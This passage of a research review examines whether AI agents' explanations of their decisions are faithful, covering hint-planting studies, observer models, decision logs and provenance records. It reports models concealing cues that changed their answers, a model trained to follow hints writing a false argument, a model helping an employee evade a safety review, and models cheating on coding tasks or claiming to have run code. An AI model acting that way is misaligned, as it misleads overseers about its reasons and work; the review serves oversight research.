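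The correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to 0.664 and 0.607 for the two models on biased hints, and to 0.536 and 0.404 on neutral words. It was as high as 0.691 on question types not included in training. Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was much weaker. A Llama model trained on neutral words scored 0.178 on biased hints, but training Llama on hints did not help with neutral words. Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. The explanations also became shorter, especially when they mentioned no influence. Shorter explanations are less likely to cite something irrelevant, but they give readers less information.

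Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that helps a reader predict the model's answers. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and the answer, then predicts how the first model would answer a changed version of the question. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. Otherwise, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state what influenced its answer, and trains on the rewrite once the simulator can use it to predict correctly. Hase and Potts also train the model to avoid the original wording. Training with rewrites reached the same performance about five times faster than reinforcement learning alone.

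The training used 1,000 questions with six kinds of planted cue. On one set of logic questions, before training, the simulator detected 12% of the cases in which a cue changed the answer. After training, it detected 87% and raised a false alarm in fewer than 3% of the cases in which the cue made no difference. The improvement extended to six new cues and, in a smaller model, to three new sets of questions.

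In one example, a wife ate the doughnut her husband was saving, and the user said they thought it was no big deal. Before training, the model noted the user's opinion but defended the answer "No" on moral grounds, without admitting that the opinion had influenced it. After training, the model still gave in to the user but acknowledged doing so. It wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer "Yes", but added: "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

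### From planted hints to real causes

A planted hint is convenient because the researcher knows exactly what to remove. But it also lets a model learn the task through an easy rule that may not carry over to other causes. For example, the model might learn to admit influence whenever the prompt contains somebody's opinion and its own answer agrees. This rule would be useful, but it would not help the model report the influence of a misleading variable name or a badly worded refund policy.

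Hase and Potts's results fit this worry. When they planted cues against an answer, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, training raised their detection score from 53% to only 57%, whereas the score for cues in favour of an answer rose from 34% to 72%. They also trained models with more general changes to the questions, such as asking about a different entity or replacing "most" with "least". This improved the simulator's accuracy by about 2 points, compared with 35 points on a different measure for planted cues. The general task left less room for improvement, since the simulator could already predict most answers. But on two of the four datasets, even the small gain came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from its reasoning. Training on planted cues did not carry over to the general changes, or vice versa.

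A model may also learn to repeat its training labels instead of reporting what it does. Cheah and colleagues measured the influence of each phrase only once, before training began. Training can change a model's decisions, so some labels may have gone out of date and taught the model to describe its earlier behaviour. Cheah and colleagues did not measure how far out of date their labels were. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) tested this problem with Qwen3-8B and planted hints, regenerating the labels at every training step so that a chosen share agreed with the model's current behaviour. When at least 70% agreed, the explanations matched the model's current behaviour better than its original behaviour. When 60% or fewer agreed, they matched neither well. Training can therefore produce explanations that reflect changes in a model's behaviour, provided most of the labels stay accurate.

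Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, look for causes of a model's behaviour in ordinary conversations instead of planting hints. They sample the model's responses to tens of thousands of prompts, and an AI investigator picks out unexpected behaviour. The investigator then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, sampling new responses each time to see which edits make the behaviour more or less common.

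A model called Gemma explained a short program containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the parameters from max and min to a and b, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The names had caused the mistake, and few people would have thought to test them. In another case, a model helped an employee get around a safety review, and the investigator traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

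Karvonen and colleagues turned the edits into training questions. They showed a model its own conversation and asked whether an edit would change what it had done. The right answer was yes if the edit had changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed it by 15 or less. They trained Qwen3-8B, using the much stronger Claude Opus as the investigator, and a far larger Qwen model, which served as its own investigator.

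Both models improved substantially on new conversations, including some from a tool that tries to provoke bad behaviour. They also improved on planted hints, which the training had not targeted. Karvonen and colleagues know of no earlier training in causal self-explanation that transferred to an entirely new setting. On the new conversations, the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training for the task and only read the same conversations.

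These were still yes-or-no questions about an edit someone else had proposed. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can rerun the model can test such an edit directly. A self-explanation would be most useful for revealing a cause nobody had suspected.

Training has not yet made such open-ended explanations reliable. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to give them, the large model's accuracy at saying whether a hint had influenced its answer rose from 0.59 to 0.68, slightly above Opus at 0.64, but the small model did not improve. The researchers also gave the explanations to other models and asked them to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak models but misled strong ones, because they contained specific, confident predictions that were often wrong.

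### Whether a model knows better than an outsider

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) presents the newest method, which adds a separate "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B to explain the assistant's behavior. The observer runs on the same weights as the assistant and can draw on the computation behind the assistant's replies, but its training rewards only accuracy about the assistant. For some training questions, the observer has to predict what the assistant will do next. For others, it has to infer the hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, under which the assistant wrote a reply.

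The researchers then tested the observer on behaviour its training had not covered, including flattery, lying under pressure, cheating on coding tasks and claiming to have run code that never ran. They scored it by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen case of the behaviour as more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection would score 1. The observer averaged 0.907, while asking the assistant directly scored 0.776. Training the observer also raised the score for the assistant's own answers to 0.892.

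To test whether sharing the assistant's weights mattered, the researchers trained two larger models on the same data about the assistant. These scored 0.684 and 0.647. The observer's lead over them probably exaggerates the benefit of privileged access, because a capable outside model with none of this training scored 0.828 by reading the transcripts. The observer's lead over that model, the best outsider, was much smaller.

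*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* acknowledges that the observer may have learned a good model of the assistant's behaviour but be unable to report internal states that never show up in its outputs. The experiment covered only one assistant. It scored only yes-or-no judgements, so it doesn't show whether the observer can explain a choice in its own words. Only 40 test cases involved cheating on coding tasks, the setting closest to an agent's work.

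Other results on privileged access conflict. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B was much better than Llama-3.1-8B at predicting how a hint would affect Qwen. Karvonen and colleagues compared nearly the same two models on their more varied questions about edits and found no advantage in either direction. Self-simulation might explain the difference, because a model can work out a one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question internally but can't do the same for a long reply whose behaviour varies between samples. But Binder and colleagues also found no advantage when their models predicted the influence of hints, so self-simulation can't be the whole explanation.

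A self-explanation can be useful even if the agent has no privileged access to how it made the decision. If a refund agent has learned from thousands of replays that notes about abuse tend to sway it, it can give a correct explanation by applying that knowledge to the current case. Another model with the same knowledge could do so too, and the shop might prefer an explainer that had not made the decision.

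To settle whether training teaches agents to do more than detect familiar hints, researchers would have to test them on kinds of causes that the training left out. Suppose a shop trained its agent on replays that removed notes and changed delivery dates. It could then ask "Why did you refuse?" about decisions that depended on something else, such as the order in which the agent received records or an ambiguous sentence in the policy. The agent would have to name those factors without prompting and avoid citing factors that made no difference. Replays would have to confirm that the factors it named affected the decisions.

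A capable reader should then predict further replays better with the explanation than with the log alone. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures this improvement as Normalized Simulatability Gain. The open-ended explanations in Karvonen and colleagues' study did not produce it for strong readers. If an agent's explanations did, the objection that training only teaches an agent to pass the test it was trained on would be much weaker.

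To show privileged access as well, the agent would have to outperform outside models given the same replays and logs. These should include a model closely related to the agent, to rule out that being similar to the agent is enough to do as well, and the model best at interpreting such records, so that the agent doesn't win only because the others are weak.

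## The view that explanations should be built from recorded state

On the third view, software should record each decision as the agent makes it, and people who ask about the decision later should get an explanation built from that record. The record can include the agent's own account, as a claim to check against the rest. Since the explanation doesn't come from the agent, it matters less whether the agent knows more about its own choices than an outsider does.

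*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fictional example to argue that explanations of share-trading agents' decisions should be built from recorded state. On Day 1, a trading agent receives an altered headline, "NVDA upgraded", and stores the belief that the outlook for the chipmaker Nvidia is positive. It buys 2,000 shares on Day 3 and orders another 1,000 on Day 5. On Day 9 it makes a loss, and someone has to find out why.

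Even an honest agent with perfect insight into its reasoning couldn't help much here. It could report that the upgrade made it expect the price to rise, but not that the headline was false, because it never found out. A reviewer with a record of the headline, its source and its arrival time could search the original news feed and find that the headline never appeared there. The agent's books also mistakenly show 3,000 shares, when it owns only 2,800 because the broker filled just 800 of the second order.

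Someone other than the agent, such as an auditor or a customer, can check a record like this. If the entries are timestamped, they show what information was available when the agent acted, even if that information has since left the agent's context. The record also doesn't depend on the agent's honesty, as long as the agent can't write to it.

Many agents write their own records. In *Claim Laundering*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model descriptions of a phone's screen before and after a step that had changed nothing. They asked it to summarise the step, using an existing Android agent's prompt that includes the instruction to "be critical". Of the 200 summaries, 39% stated that the step had worked. The researchers then gave the summaries and the unchanged screens to three models that decide whether a task is finished. After a false summary, these models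 declared the task finished in 77%, 94% and 80% of cases, compared with 26%, 48% and 27% after an accurate one. A false entry can therefore mislead the agent as well as anybody who reviews its work.

### Programs that could explain themselves

The idea of explaining an agent from its state is older than language models. In the 1980s the philosopher Michael Bratman described action as the product of beliefs, desires and intentions, and engineers later built software on the same model. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) names the Procedural Reasoning System as one of the earliest examples. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes how such a program updates its beliefs about the world, generates possible goals from them, narrows these to a consistent set it can achieve, and acts on plans for those goals.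 A belief in such a program is just an entry in a data structure, such as "Ann is in her office: false".

The program picks its actions by reading these entries, so a record of them shows why it acted. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes an approach in which a log keeps all of an agent's past beliefs and goals, and an algorithm selects the ones that explain a given action.

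Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, works through the case of an agent that wants coffee. The kitchen has free but poor coffee and requires a staff card, a colleague called Ann has better coffee in her office, and a shop sells good coffee for money. A tree lists these options and the conditions for each. Suppose the agent fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. To explain why it fetched the card, an algorithm climbs the tree from that action and collects the goals it served, the conditions that allowed it or ruled out alternatives, and the agent's preferences among the options still open. It finds six factors:

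- the agent wanted kitchen coffee;
- its own card was available;
- the kitchen option's condition, that a staff card be available, held;
- Ann was not in her office;
- the agent preferred its own card to a colleague's;
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If somebody asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, only two facts are relevant: its own card was available, and the agent preferred to use that one.

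Every item in these answers was part of the actual decision, but that didn't make the answers useful. Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred the shorter, contrastive ones, but no clear benefit from giving explanations at all. In some situations, a full explanation was worse than none.

Planning programs allow a similar kind of explanation. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting state to a goal, using a list of what each action requires and what it changes. An early step is usually included because a later one depends on it, and the plan contains that dependency explicitly.

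The view also draws on research on provenance, the history of where data came from and what happened to it. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium published PROV-DM, a general model for such histories. It links files and other things to the activities that used or produced them, and to the people or programs responsible. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this model in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works. They represent an agent's run as a graph, and distinguish a view of the whole process from a narrower view of which evidence supports which claims. They separate the two because a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it.

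A belief-desire-intention agent's state determines what it does, whereas a provenance graph can describe any process, including one that nobody understands. Developers of language-model agents can likewise either let explicit state determine the action or let a model choose the action and record the state alongside it.

### When explicit state decides the action

A rule engine is the simplest way to let state decide. Suppose the refund agent only finds the order number in the customer's message and passes it to a program, which looks up the dates and applies one rule:

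if request date − delivery date > 30 days, refuse; otherwise, refund.

The program calculates 34 days and refuses. The explanation "34 days is more than 30" is guaranteed to be faithful, because the program reads nothing else. The note calling the customer abusive can't have affected the result, and anyone can confirm this from the code without running the decision again.

A planner or a solver can do the same job for harder problems. For example, a model might write the constraints on a delivery schedule as a program, and a solver would then find a schedule that satisfies them. Ren and colleagues describe trading agents that write their signals as formulas, which people can inspect and test on past data more easily than decisions written in free text.

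The guarantee covers only the step the program carries out. If the model passes on the wrong order number, the program will apply the rule correctly to the wrong order. If the model writes the rule itself, and the note leads it to set a limit of 14 days instead of 30, the program's explanation will be accurate even though the note caused the refusal.

Ren and colleagues discuss a financial design, Authority-Inference Separation, that makes this division explicit. The agent can only propose a trade in a fixed format. A separate program checks the agent's identity, its mandate, the policy version and any approvals, then issues a token that is valid only for that trade. Its designers tested it with 36 attacks attempting unauthorised actions. All 36 succeeded against an agent without the program, and 20 succeeded against an agent that only had the rules in its prompt. The program blocked all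 36 and still allowed all 8 legitimate requests. Its log records why a trade was or wasn't authorised, but not why the agent proposed it.

This limit matters especially for refusals. If the shop's program checked refunds only before paying them, it would not run in the day-34 case, because the agent refused without proposing a payment. To use the rule to explain refusals, the shop would have to send every request through the program, including those the agent would refuse.

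One reason to use a language model is that some requests don't fit a rule. A customer might write that she was in hospital when the parcel arrived and ask for an exception. The shop could write a rule for hospital stays, but it can't write one for every excuse, so it has to leave some cases to the model's judgement.

### Fitting a decision tree to an agent

If a model's choices don't follow explicit rules, it may still be possible to find rules that imitate them. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, do this with a decision tree, which reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. They observe which action a the agent takes in each state s, then look for the tree π̂ that imitates it best:

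π̂ = the tree π with the smallest average loss L(s, a, π),

where L is larger when the tree's choice differs from the agent's. To explain one action, they take the tests on the path that leads to it and have a language model put them into plain English.

They tried this in a simulated rescue mission in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Some agents explored every room before doing anything else, while others cleared rubble and helped victims as soon as they found them. The agents followed hand-written rules, so the researchers knew their real strategies. In the hardest cases, both strategies would have produced the same move. For agents that explored first, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 18 of 20 such cases when given the path through the tree. It identified none when given examples of the agent's behaviour instead, or no information about its behaviour. Without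 the path, it assumed that a rescue agent would be trying to rescue people, much as the people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments gave the reasons that seemed most natural.

A decision tree falls between the two designs. Its path explains the tree's choice exactly, but the tree only approximates the agent. Sometimes the path leads to an action that the agent didn't take, and a shop could measure this error by counting the mismatches. The tree can also reach the same action as the agent for a different reason, which is harder to detect. Suppose every customer who asked late also had an unfavourable note. A tree that tested only the date could predict all the refusals even if the agent had relied entirely on the notes.

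Zhang and colleagues accept that their explanations aren't guaranteed to match the agent's actual decision process, but argue that an explanation only needs to be faithful enough to be useful. In a study with 29 participants, people predicted an agent's next move about as well with these explanations as with an expert's. But the language model that puts the path into words is a second source of error, because it can invent facts and participants couldn't tell which explanations contained them. The method also requires structured inputs, so a shop would have to turn its agent's conversations into features such as "days since delivery" and "note on file". The tree could never show the influence of anything it left out.

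### When a model decides and software keeps the record

A record made alongside the model has to be detailed enough for somebody to reconstruct the decision later. Ren and colleagues describe the fields it would contain for the Day 5 share order, each covering a different aspect of the decision.

The record begins with the inputs, their sources and their arrival times. In the example, the inputs are the headline, which came from a particular news feed on Day 1, and share prices up to Day 5. A reviewer can use the times to rule out information that arrived after the order, and the sources to check each item against the original. A list of inputs still omits what the model learned in training. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which a model identified COVID-19 as a risk when reading companies' earnings calls from 2019, which could not have contained information about the pandemic.

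Retrieved context is what the agent fetched from its memory or from documents. On Day 5 it includes the belief that Nvidia's outlook is positive. A link marked "derived_from" connects the belief to the headline, and another marked "uses_context" connects the order to the belief. These links let a reviewer trace the loss back to the headline, then forward to both share orders, and exclude a Day 4 bond trade that never used the belief. Similarly, a shop that found a note about abuse filed under the wrong customer could look up every decision that had the note in its context, although it would still have to find out which of them the note had changed.

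The record should also include the state of the objects involved. Ren and colleagues cover this under "state and memory", which includes an agent's positions, cash and stored beliefs. For the refund, the relevant state would be the order's dates and status. The record should hold a copy of these from the moment of the decision, because databases change. If the carrier corrects a delivery date on Tuesday, the current entry no longer shows what the agent could have seen on Monday.

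The model's version, prompt and sampling settings matter to anyone rerunning the decision. Vendors can update a model without telling the businesses that use it, and even an unchanged model may give a different answer. In a study that Ren and colleagues review, a researcher reran financial agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times, and the most capable models gave the same answer in only 50% to 96% of cases. A reviewer who gets a different answer needs the version and settings to tell whether the model has changed or has sampled a different output.

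The agent's intent is the action it proposed, in a fixed format, such as an order to buy 1,000 Nvidia shares. Free text is a poor substitute because, as *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) observes, nobody can independently assess a choice buried in a reasoning trace without first identifying the alternatives and the criterion for choosing among them. The agent could state these when it proposes the action. In *TriEx* (2026), agents playing games against each other fill in a machine-readable record before every move. The record commits them to an action and includes estimates, such as the odds on a bet, that the researchers can compare with calculated values. *TriEx* treats the record as a hypothesis about the agent's reasoning. The fixed format makes the agent's claims specific enough to test, though they may still be false, and the agent has to make them before it knows how the move turns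 out.

Ren and colleagues also record the agent's rationale ("Upgrade signals upside") and its stated confidence of 90%. No other field in their example relies solely on what the agent says.

The next fields show why the order went ahead. A rule check compared it with the agent's limit of 3,000 shares, and the head of the trading desk approved it. Neither entry explains why the agent wanted to buy. The record ends with the outcome, here the broker's confirmation that it filled 800 of the 1,000 shares.

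### How far to trust each field

Ren and colleagues rank these fields in the way an auditor ranks evidence. They consider whether somebody declared, observed or inferred a fact, what kind of test supports it, and whether anyone could have altered the record. This gives five levels, from weakest to strongest:

- the agent's own account of its reasoning and confidence;
- internal records, such as logs of orders, tool calls and memory;
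- re-performance, which means running the decision again, and stress tests;
- inspection of the model's internals;
- confirmation from outside, such as a broker's statement.

For the refund, the agent's statement "outside the window" would rank lowest and the carrier's own delivery record highest. Ren and colleagues conclude that nobody should approve any stage of an agent's work based only on the agent's account.

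This ranking measures how reliable a piece of evidence is, but not which question it helps answer. The carrier's record is excellent evidence that the parcel arrived 34 days before the request, but not of whether the note affected the agent. Rerunning the decision without the note ranks lower but tests that directly. A reviewer who preferred the highest-ranked evidence could end up with a well-documented justification for the decision and no evidence about its cause.

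A detailed log also deserves little trust if the agent can edit it. Ren and colleagues count such a log as self-report. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that stores its evidence separately from the agent's permissions. Its records link what the agent intended to the approval it received and the result, but a record of an earlier approval never authorises a new action. An administrator with direct access to the database can still change the records. Wang and colleagues found that few of the works they surveyed report any way to detect tampering. This matters in a dispute between a customer and a shop, because the shop controls the evidence about its own agent, even where the law requires it to keep logs.

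Ren and colleagues propose testing a set of records by whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone. When they apply this test to research on trading agents, they look for five elements: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link from the order to the intent behind it, the model's version and configuration, and any human intervention. The most that any study they reviewed records is three.

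The result is provisional because one person coded the studies, often from summaries. The survey's introduction also describes the test differently, listing retrieved context, tool calls and outputs instead of reasoning, intent and model version. Many of the studies were benchmarks or simulations not designed to document individual decisions, so the finding is better evidence of what researchers choose to study than of what a firm could record. But it does mean the case for complete records rests mostly on argument, because researchers haven't yet built them and tested whether reviewers can use them.

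### From a claim back to its evidence

A complete record can be too long to read, and a reviewer usually wants to know only what supports one sentence in the agent's final report. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that organises a log around such sentences. This system is unrelated to LedgerAgent, the customer-service system that stores lookups in a typed dictionary.

LEDGER runs alongside an unmodified agent (Codex in the tests) and copies its messages, tool calls and results. It builds a layered graph from these. The bottom layer holds Trace Records, the copied events in their original order. The next layer holds Evidence Nodes, each of which either groups a few related records into one unit of work, such as a command and its output, or represents an object such as a file or a plot. The top layer groups these nodes into phases of the task, such as inspecting data or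 checking results.

Six types of link connect the parts of the graph. A requirement *frames* the work that follows it. A command *uses* one file and *produces* another, and its result *informs* the next step. A *checked_by* link connects a change to the test that checked it, and evidence *supports* a claim. A reviewer can start from a claim in the final report, follow these links back to a file or a test, and open the original records.

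In one of two worked examples, Codex added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, to find a shortest path that visits given points in order. The first version passed its tests. Codex then looked at how similar functions handle missing points, added a safeguard and wrote a test for it. Its final message reported a single passing test run and did not show what each test had covered. The reviewer could see in the graph that the first run had tested the order of the points and that a later one had tested the safeguard.

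The Trace Records deserve more trust than the layers above them because ordinary software produces them by fixed rules. A language model, which Kim and colleagues call the tracer, reads the records and infers everything above them, including which events belong together and how they are linked. A *supports* link is therefore the tracer's judgement that some evidence justifies a claim. An *informs* link is its judgement, based on the order and content of the log, that a result shaped the agent's next step. That judgement could be a rationalisation just as easily as the agent's own explanation could.

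Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these inferences can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, and they call the graph an aid to auditing. They keep the original records one click away and recommend replacing inferred links with recorded ones where possible. For example, software that tracks file access could record which command changed a file, so a model wouldn't have to infer it from the text. They haven't measured whether the graph helps reviewers find more errors or work faster.

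### Finding faults in a trace

Chaduvula and colleagues, who argued for explaining whole trajectories, tested the idea by looking for faults in recorded runs. The runs covered 50 airline customer-service tasks, such as rebooking or cancelling a flight, and 33 tasks that required finding information on the web. GPT-5 read the log of each run without being told the outcome and flagged six kinds of fault. These included choosing the wrong tool and losing track of the state of the task, for instance by acting on an outdated constraint or confusing two bookings.

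On the airline tasks, Chaduvula and colleagues found state-tracking faults in 53% of the failed runs and 19% of the successful ones. Agents succeeded in 38% of runs with such a fault and 74% of runs without one. These results are consistent with the argument for structured state, since an agent that can look up a booking's current values has less to keep track of in its prompt.

The evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers looked for six kinds of fault in only 50 runs, so one gap of this size could be partly luck. The percentages also imply 31 successes and 19 failures, whereas the overall results are 28 and 22. On the web tasks, the judge flagged state-tracking faults about equally often in failed and successful runs, but two successes are too few for a useful comparison. Incorrect tool calls appeared in 45% of successful airline runs and 32% of failed ones, perhaps because agents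 recovered from them. A fault in a log may therefore not have affected the outcome.

Chaduvula and colleagues compared this with a standard statistical method. They reduced each run to a list of the faults it contained, trained a simple model to predict success from the list, and calculated how much each fault contributed to the predictions. The method ranked the faults by overall importance but couldn't locate the mistake in a particular run. Reading the log can locate it. If an agent used an outdated fare in step 12, the log will show where the fare came from and when it changed.

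That identifies a possible cause. To test it, somebody would have to correct the fare, rerun the task from step 12, and see whether the agent succeeds. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend packaging an explanation with the evidence behind it and the results of such checks.

### The refund as a record

The table shows what a record of the day-34 refusal might contain if a language model made the decision. The values are invented. The shop's program applies the 30-day rule after the agent has chosen, so the program's result didn't influence that choice.

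| Field | Recorded value | Origin of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Refund for order 1234, 5 April, 10:14 | Message system |
| Order state | Delivered 2 March; no earlier refund | Carrier's scan and order database, copied at 10:14 |
| Policy | Version 12: refunds up to 30 days after delivery | Policy database |
| Retrieved context | Order 1234; policy version 12; staff note of 9 January calling the customer abusive | Tool-call log |
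| Model | Model version, prompt version and sampling settings | Agent software |
| Intent | Refuse refund, order 1234 | Agent, in a fixed format |
| Stated reason | "Outside the window" | Agent |
| Rule check | 34 days exceeds 30; not eligible | Shop's program |
| Approval | None; refusals don't require it | Approval system |
| Outcome | Refusal sent at 10:15; no payment | Message and payment logs |
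| Replay | None | Nobody has rerun the decision |

Ren and colleagues allow a readable account of a decision as long as every statement cites the records behind it. For the refund, it could read as follows, with the fields in brackets:

> The customer asked for a refund on order 1234 on 5 April (request). The carrier had delivered the order on 2 March (order state). The shop's policy allowed refunds for up to 30 days after delivery (policy). The agent refused (intent) and told the customer that the request fell "outside the window" (stated reason). The shop's program calculated that 34 days had passed and confirmed that the order was not eligible (rule check). The agent's context also included a staff note that called the customer abusive (retrieved context). Nobody has tested whether the note affected the refusal (replay).

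This is more useful to the customer than the agent's three words. If the parcel really came on 9 March, she can dispute the delivery date and ask the shop to check it with the carrier. She also learns about the note, which the agent never mentioned.

The shop might prefer to leave out the last two sentences. The remaining sentences would still be true and cite a field, but the customer would have no reason to suspect that anything other than the date was involved. Requiring citations prevents the writer from inventing facts but still allows it to leave some out. The shop could reduce this risk by requiring the explanation to mention everything in the retrieved context that concerns the customer, or by giving her the record itself.

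The account also never uses the word "because", since nothing in the record shows that the agent refused because of the dates. If the shop's program had made the decision, the shop could have used the word.

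## Do the reasons a model gives match what drove its choice?

The agent said it refused on day 34 because of the dates, but the record does not show whether that was the reason. Researchers have tested in several ways how often such reasons are right, and their results look contradictory. On one test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, failed to mention a real influence on its answers about three times in four. On another, it contradicted its own reasoning in fewer than one case in 2,000.

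### Planted cues

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the first of these tests to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added misleading features to the prompts for hard reasoning tasks. Some prompts contained example questions whose answers followed a pattern, and others attributed an answer to an authority figure. These features changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning did not mention them, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers never mentioned the position of the stockings.

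In April 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, both since superseded. These reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers added a hint to a multiple-choice question, checked that the model had used it, and looked for any mention of it in the chain of thought. Some hints were neutral, such as a professor's opinion. Others were meant to be troubling, such as a message that gave the answer and said the model had gained unauthorised access to a system.

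When Claude used a hint, it mentioned it 25% of the time, and R1 did so 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity can't explain these omissions, though Zaman and Srivastava suggested it as a reason for some omissions in smaller models.

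Anthropic then tried to raise the mention rate by training Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, where it would need its written reasoning more. The rate rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to follow the hint in more than 99% of cases and in most settings mentioned it less than 2% of the time. One model was asked which of four things increases the risk of cancer, with a hint pointing to fish, and wrote a long argument for fish.

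An argument like that is worse than an incomplete explanation because its reasons are also false. The training in this experiment deliberately rewarded the behaviour, but a business could do the same by accident. If a shop rewarded its agent for keeping refunds low, the agent might learn to refuse valid requests and find something in the policy to justify each refusal.

Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that their quiz questions were unlike real tasks and easy enough for the models to answer without written reasoning. On harder problems, a model might have to write down what it is relying on.

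Young repeated the test in early 2026 on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a text hint changed the answer to the one it suggested. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was almost unrelated to model size.

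The kind of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints said to come from unauthorised access and 77.7% of those describing an automated grader, but only 53.9% of those citing a professor. They acknowledged 35.5% of hints that they had previously given a certain answer themselves. The staff note in the refund case is probably most like the professor's hint, since both give somebody's opinion.

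A customer usually sees only the agent's final message. Young's keyword search found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the prompt told them only to select one answer, so they had little reason to explain themselves in the final answer. The gap might have been smaller if they had been asked for their reasons.

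### What counts as admitting an influence

In Young's study, R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of cases, almost twice Anthropic's figure for R1. Young's hints were more explicit, and the version of R1 may have been different. The two studies also used different ways of deciding what counted as an acknowledgement.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how much that last difference can matter. Three automated methods judged the same 10,276 chains of thought. A search for set phrases found acknowledgements in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three language models to examine the rest raised this to 82.6%. A separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found acknowledgements in only 69.7%. For the professor's hint, the panel method found them in 97.3% of cases and Claude in 53.9%. The model Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the panel method and seventh under Claude.

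The phrase search counted any mention of the hint, while Claude had to decide whether the model had relied on it. Suppose a model writes that a professor favours A but that it will solve the problem independently, and then argues for A. If it would have answered B without the hint, its explanation is unfaithful even though it mentions the hint. Claude's stricter standard is therefore closer to what a customer needs. But Claude judged reliance from the text alone, which can't show whether the model really worked independently.

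The measurement also depends on whether the hint changed the answer, which is uncertain too. Young ran each question once without hints and once with each hint, and Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that single runs are weak evidence. Sometimes a model will switch to the hinted answer by chance, in which case it is right not to mention the hint. Young turned off deliberate random sampling, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

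In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) found that eleven models mentioned planted hints in 20.7% of trials when they had no special instructions. This figure includes trials in which the hint had no effect, so it isn't comparable with the others. Mehta then asked the models directly whether they had noticed any hints and whether these had influenced them. They said they had noticed a hint in 99.4% of cases, which Mehta takes to mean that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them.

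A model that reported the hint when Mehta asked about it had not necessarily used it in its first answer. The question with the hint was still in the conversation, so the model could have found the hint then. Asking about hints can also produce false reports. When Mehta instructed models in advance to report any hints, they did so every time in the main experiment, but they also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of prompts that contained none. That figure is doubtful because Mehta detected reports by searching for words such as "hint" and "metadata", so a reply that there were no hints could have counted as reporting one.

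A shop would face the same problem if it asked its agent, "Did the note affect your decision?" The shop could learn little from a yes without knowing how often the agent says yes when the note made no difference.

### Reversed questions

Planted cues are artificial, and a model might explain its choices more accurately when nobody is trying to mislead it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in answers to ordinary questions by asking each question in two opposite forms.

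In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning in one of them that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

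If the model had really been using that standard, it should have applied it to the first question too. Each argument looks reasonable by itself, and a reader can tell that something else affected the answer only by comparing the two. Arcuschin and colleagues think the model leaned towards "no" on questions of this form and found an argument to match.

They built 4,834 such pairs about subjects such as places, films and books, and had 15 models answer each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

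- the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points;
- across similar questions, its answers leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points from an even split;
- it did worse on the version whose correct answer went against that lean.

The first condition excludes occasional slips. The other two connect the contradiction to a general tendency that the reasoning doesn't mention.

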